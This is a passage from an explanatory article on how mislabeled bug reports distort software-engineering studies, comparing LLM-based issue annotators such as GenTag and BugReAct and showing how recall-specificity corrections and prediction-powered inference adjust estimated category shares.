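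Rodríguez-Pérez, Nagappan and Robles (2021) found in *Watch out for Extrinsic Bugs!* that 29.1% of 1,880 supposed bugs in the OpenStack project were mislabeled. Including these lowered their models' AUC by up to 4 percentage points, a larger effect than they had expected. AUC measures how well a model ranks risky code changes above safe ones.

The effect of mislabeling therefore depends largely on how the labels are used. A model can learn a useful pattern from many imperfect examples, and a ranking can stay the same if the errors affect every competitor in a similar way. Mislabeling directly distorts a count, though, because each wrongly included issue adds one to the total.

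A classifier can have the same problem even when its overall score looks good. In *On the Feasibility of Automated Prediction of Bug and Non-Bug Issues*, Herbold, Trautsch and Trautsch (2020) trained one version of a bug classifier on about 31,000 issues with checked labels and another on about 608,000 with unchecked ones. The two did not differ significantly in F1, a score that combines precision and recall. But when the classifier was trained on unchecked labels, its recall was nearly always above 90% and its precision was only 30% to 70%. At 90% recall and 50% precision, it would label 180 issues as bugs for every 100 real bugs.

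Wrong labels can also distort comparisons between projects. Suppose two projects each have 1,000 issues labeled as bugs, one with the lowest error rate that Herzig and colleagues found and the other with the highest. The first has about 751 real bugs and the second about 592. Because some people mislabel far more often than others, a few prolific reporters could create such a gap.

### Annotation by language models

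Rereading issues by hand is slow. Herzig and colleagues spent 725 hours doing it. GenTag, a classifier built by Asad and colleagues, costs about $0.0003 per issue. It prompts GPT-4o mini three times to choose among 13 categories and takes the majority answer. The researchers then merge the 12 categories other than "bug" into "not a bug".

GenTag was compared with two other prompts on the same 5,591 issues from Herzig's data. One was an earlier prompt that offered only a few categories, such as bug, feature, documentation and question. The other was Herzig's original guidelines for the 13 categories, before they were revised for a language model. The last column is recall divided by precision, times 100.

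| Prompt | Precision for bugs | Recall for bugs | Issues called bugs per 100 real bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few categories | 0.61 | 0.98 | 161 |
| 13 categories, original guidelines | 0.91 | 0.65 | 71 |
| 13 categories, revised guidelines | 0.83 | 0.88 | 106 |

When the model had only a few categories, some issues fit none of them. It called a report about the misspelling "Trasaction" in the code a bug, while GenTag correctly chose "refactoring", a change to code that leaves its behaviour the same. Adding categories was not enough, because with the original guidelines the model missed a third of the bugs. F1 is a poor way to choose an annotator for counting failures. The prompts in the first two rows have the same F1 for bugs, 0.76, yet one would overstate the number of bugs by 61% and the other would understate it by 29%.

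Whether a model can replace human annotators depends on the task. *Can LLMs Replace Manual Annotation of Software Engineering Artifacts?* (Ahmed, Devanbu and colleagues, 2024) tested six models on ten annotation tasks. According to *From Brittle to Robust* (2026), the models reached moderate to substantial agreement with people on six of the ten. They did much worse on tasks that need a lot of context, such as judging warnings from a tool that checks code for errors.

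Ahmed and colleagues suggest checking whether different models agree before relying on them for a task, but different models can make the same mistake. Running one model three times, as GenTag does, removes some random variation but not consistent errors.

Even recent systems have trouble deciding whether a report describes a real bug. In *An Empirical Study on Improving LLM-Based Issue Classification through Domain-Informed Analysis* (2026), rewording the prompt raised accuracy to at most 81.5%. The researchers then had experts study the model's mistakes and redesigned the process to address them, which raised accuracy to 82.7%. The models were better at judging where a bug came from than whether the report was valid. The best version still missed about a quarter of extrinsic bugs, which come from changes outside the project, such as changes in another company's software. AI tools can have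 such bugs because many of them depend on a model that someone else runs and updates.

Islam and colleagues built an agent, BugReAct, that looks up a problem in the documentation of eight libraries and in two developer forums, then writes an explanation. A language model reads the explanation together with the post and chooses the categories. Using Gemini 2.5 Flash, the system had an average F1 of 64% for bug type, root cause and effect on posts from Stack Overflow and GitHub, compared with 26% when the searches were disabled. The searches help, but many annotations are still wrong.

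On posts from Hugging Face's forums, BugReAct matched 39.4% of a human annotator's choices when it saw only the title and text, and 59.3% when it also saw replies that the annotator had marked as solutions. The higher figure is a poor guide to how well the agent would do on posts that no one has read, because a person had already identified the solutions.

The standard of comparison in this test was also weak. The match rates compare the agent with one person's judgment, which nobody checked independently because the reviewer could see both that person's choices and the agent's.

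The models named here are all now well behind the best ones. A newer model would probably make fewer errors, and those errors could be biased in the opposite direction, so researchers would have to measure its recall and specificity rather than reuse an older model's.

### Correcting a share

If a researcher knows how often an annotator makes each kind of mistake, simple algebra can correct the count. The annotator assigns a category to some posts that belong in it and some that don't:

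observed share = recall × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Collecting the terms that contain the true share gives

observed share = (recall + specificity − 1) × true share + (1 − specificity)

and solving for the true share gives

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) ÷ (recall + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to judgments by language models.

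It can be used on the 34.82% of issues that GenTag called non-bugs. Asad and colleagues checked 382 issues by hand and found that GenTag had recognised 93% of the non-bugs, which is its recall here, and 93% of the bugs, which is its specificity. The corrected share is

(0.3482 + 0.93 − 1) ÷ (0.93 + 0.93 − 1) = 0.2782 ÷ 0.86 = 32.3%

The researchers had found 120 non-bugs (31.4%) among the 382 issues by hand. The two figures are close, but this is weak confirmation because the error rates come from the same 382 issues. The published rates imply that GenTag missed 9 of the non-bugs in that sample and labeled 19 bugs as non-bugs, which gives 130 non-bugs (34.0%). The formula has to turn 34.0% back into 31.4% when it is applied to that sample.

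The corrected share changes when the error rates come from other data. On Herzig's issues, GenTag recognised 90% of the non-bugs and 88% of the bugs, and correcting with those rates gives a share of 29.3%. The corrected share therefore depends a good deal on whether the annotator performs equally well on both sets of posts.

The correction can be large for a less common category. Zhang and colleagues attributed 10.0% of their bugs to AI logic and behaviour but published no error rates. If their recall was 80% and their specificity 95%, the true share would be

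(0.10 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.05 ÷ 0.75 = 6.7%

Suppose annotators assign 100 of 1,000 bugs to a category. If their recall is 80% and their specificity is 95%, about 67 bugs actually belong to it. The annotators found 53 of those and wrongly added 47 others. If they were stricter, with a recall of 60% and a specificity of 99%, about 153 bugs would belong to it. Without error rates, there is no way to tell which estimate is closer.

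Lee and colleagues show that the direction of the error depends on how common the category is. The observed share is correct when the true share equals

(1 − specificity) ÷ (2 − recall − specificity)

If annotators label a category with 80% recall and 95% specificity, false positives and false negatives cancel out when the category's true share is 20%. Annotation errors inflate the counts of categories below that share and reduce the counts of those above it, so they can make a table of causes look more even than it should.

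For very rare categories, the formula may give an impossible answer. In the same study, 1.7% of the bugs were annotated as security bugs. If the specificity was 98%, the top of the fraction is 0.017 + 0.98 − 1 = −0.003, so the estimated share is negative. At that specificity, wrong annotations would put about 2% of the bugs in this category even if none were security bugs, so we can't conclude from the observed 1.7% that there were any.

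The solution is to reread the posts. The 1.7% is about 66 of the 3,864 bugs, few enough for one person to reread in a day. If 50 of them were clearly security bugs, the category would be real and would contain at least 1.3% of all the bugs. Rereading only those 66 would miss any security bugs that the annotators had put in other categories.

The formula also fails for poor annotators, because it becomes unstable when recall + specificity − 1 is small (*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, 2026). If recall and specificity are both 55%, the formula divides by 0.10, so a chance error of 1 point in the observed share becomes an error of 10 points in the corrected one. If both are 50%, the annotator does no better than guessing and no correction is possible.

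Researchers should also include the uncertainty in the error rates when they correct a count. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this for GPT-5.4, which judged whether pairs of comments on scientific papers were similar. Of 164 pairs that people had also judged, the model correctly identified 61 of the 70 similar pairs (recall) and 91 of the 94 others (specificity). The researchers repeated the correction 10,000 times, each time randomly varying the error rates and the selection of the 82 papers, and used the middle 95% of the results as the interval. They drew whole papers because comments on the same paper are related. A study of issue trackers could similarly draw whole projects.

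### Combining human and model annotations

Prediction-powered inference is a different way to correct a share. People annotate a random sample of the posts, a model annotates all of them, and the sample shows how far the model's share is off. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced the method. For a share, it works like this:

estimate = model's share in the unread posts + (people's share in the sample − model's share in the sample)

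For the non-bugs in the five datasets, this is about 34.8% + (31.4% − 34.0%), or 32.2%. The researcher doesn't need to calculate recall or specificity. If the model is bad, the estimate is still correct on average but less precise.

A refinement called *PPI++* (2023) weights the model's annotations, using the data to find the weight that makes the estimate most precise. A weight of 0 leaves those annotations out, and a weight of 1 gives the original method.

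Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that in large samples prediction-powered inference is more precise than the correction based on recall and specificity. Their formulas can be used to compare the margins of error for the share of non-bugs in the five datasets and for an invented category with a true share of 6.7% among 4,000 posts, annotated by a model with 80% recall and 95% specificity.

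| Method | Non-bugs, 382 issues read by people | Rare category, 300 posts read by people |
|---|---|---|
| People's sample alone | ±4.7 points | ±2.8 points |
| Correction by recall and specificity | ±3.0 | ±3.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±2.7 | ±2.9 |
| PPI++ | ±2.5 | ±2.3 |

For the non-bugs, the model's annotations make every estimate more precise. With prediction-powered inference, having people read 382 issues gives about the same precision as having them read 1,180 without a model. For the rare category, the correction formula gives a less precise estimate than using only the 300 posts that people read. Nearly half the posts that the model puts in this category are wrong, and the sample has only about 20 posts that belong in it, too few to measure recall well. PPI++ still improves precision because it gives the model's annotations about half weight.

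*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas and software that use the same reasoning to calculate how many posts people should read. According to the paper, treating the model's annotations as if people had made them leads to samples that are too small. To estimate the rare category to within 2 points, people would have to read about 600 posts without a model or about 390 with PPI++.

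*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) sets out the method's assumptions. One is that the posts people annotate come from the same population as the rest, which a random sample ensures. A sample of popular or well-explained posts would not work, because the model probably makes fewer mistakes on those.

The model must also be independent of the sample. If researchers keep rewriting a prompt until it matches their 300 annotations, the model will seem more accurate on those posts than it is on the others. The correction will be wrong and the margin of error too narrow. They should develop the prompt on one set of posts and measure the model's errors on another.

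The model also needs the same information for every post. BugReAct's test with solutions would break this rule because a person had marked the helpful replies, which nobody will have done for thousands of unread posts. A fair test would give the agent either all the replies or none.

Even under these assumptions, the method treats the human annotations as correct, so it estimates the share the annotators would have reported if they had read every post.

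A correction estimated from one tool's reports can make the result for another tool less accurate. Suppose silent errors make up 30% of the reports for one tool and 10% for another, and a model annotates both sets with 80% recall and 95% specificity. The annotations will give a share of 27.5% for the first tool, which is 2.5 points too low, and 12.5% for the second, which is 2.5 points too high. If researchers have people annotate a sample from only the first tool and then add 2.5 points to both results, they will get 15% for the second tool instead of the correct 10%.

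Lee and colleagues point out that correcting by recall and specificity avoids this problem, because it still works when the category's true share changes. Here it gives the correct 10%. But recall and specificity have to be the same for both tools, and they may well differ if one tool's users post detailed logs and the other's write two lines, so it is safer to draw a separate random sample for each tool.

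A purely random sample contains few examples of a rare category. Researchers can instead read a larger share of the posts that the model flags, as long as every post has a known chance of selection and they weight the results accordingly. If a model flagged 66 of 3,864 posts as security bugs, they might read all 66 and a random 190 of the others, or about one in 20. Each security bug among those 190 would then count as 20. One such bug would raise the estimated share of security bugs by about half a percentage point, so the margin of error would still be wide.
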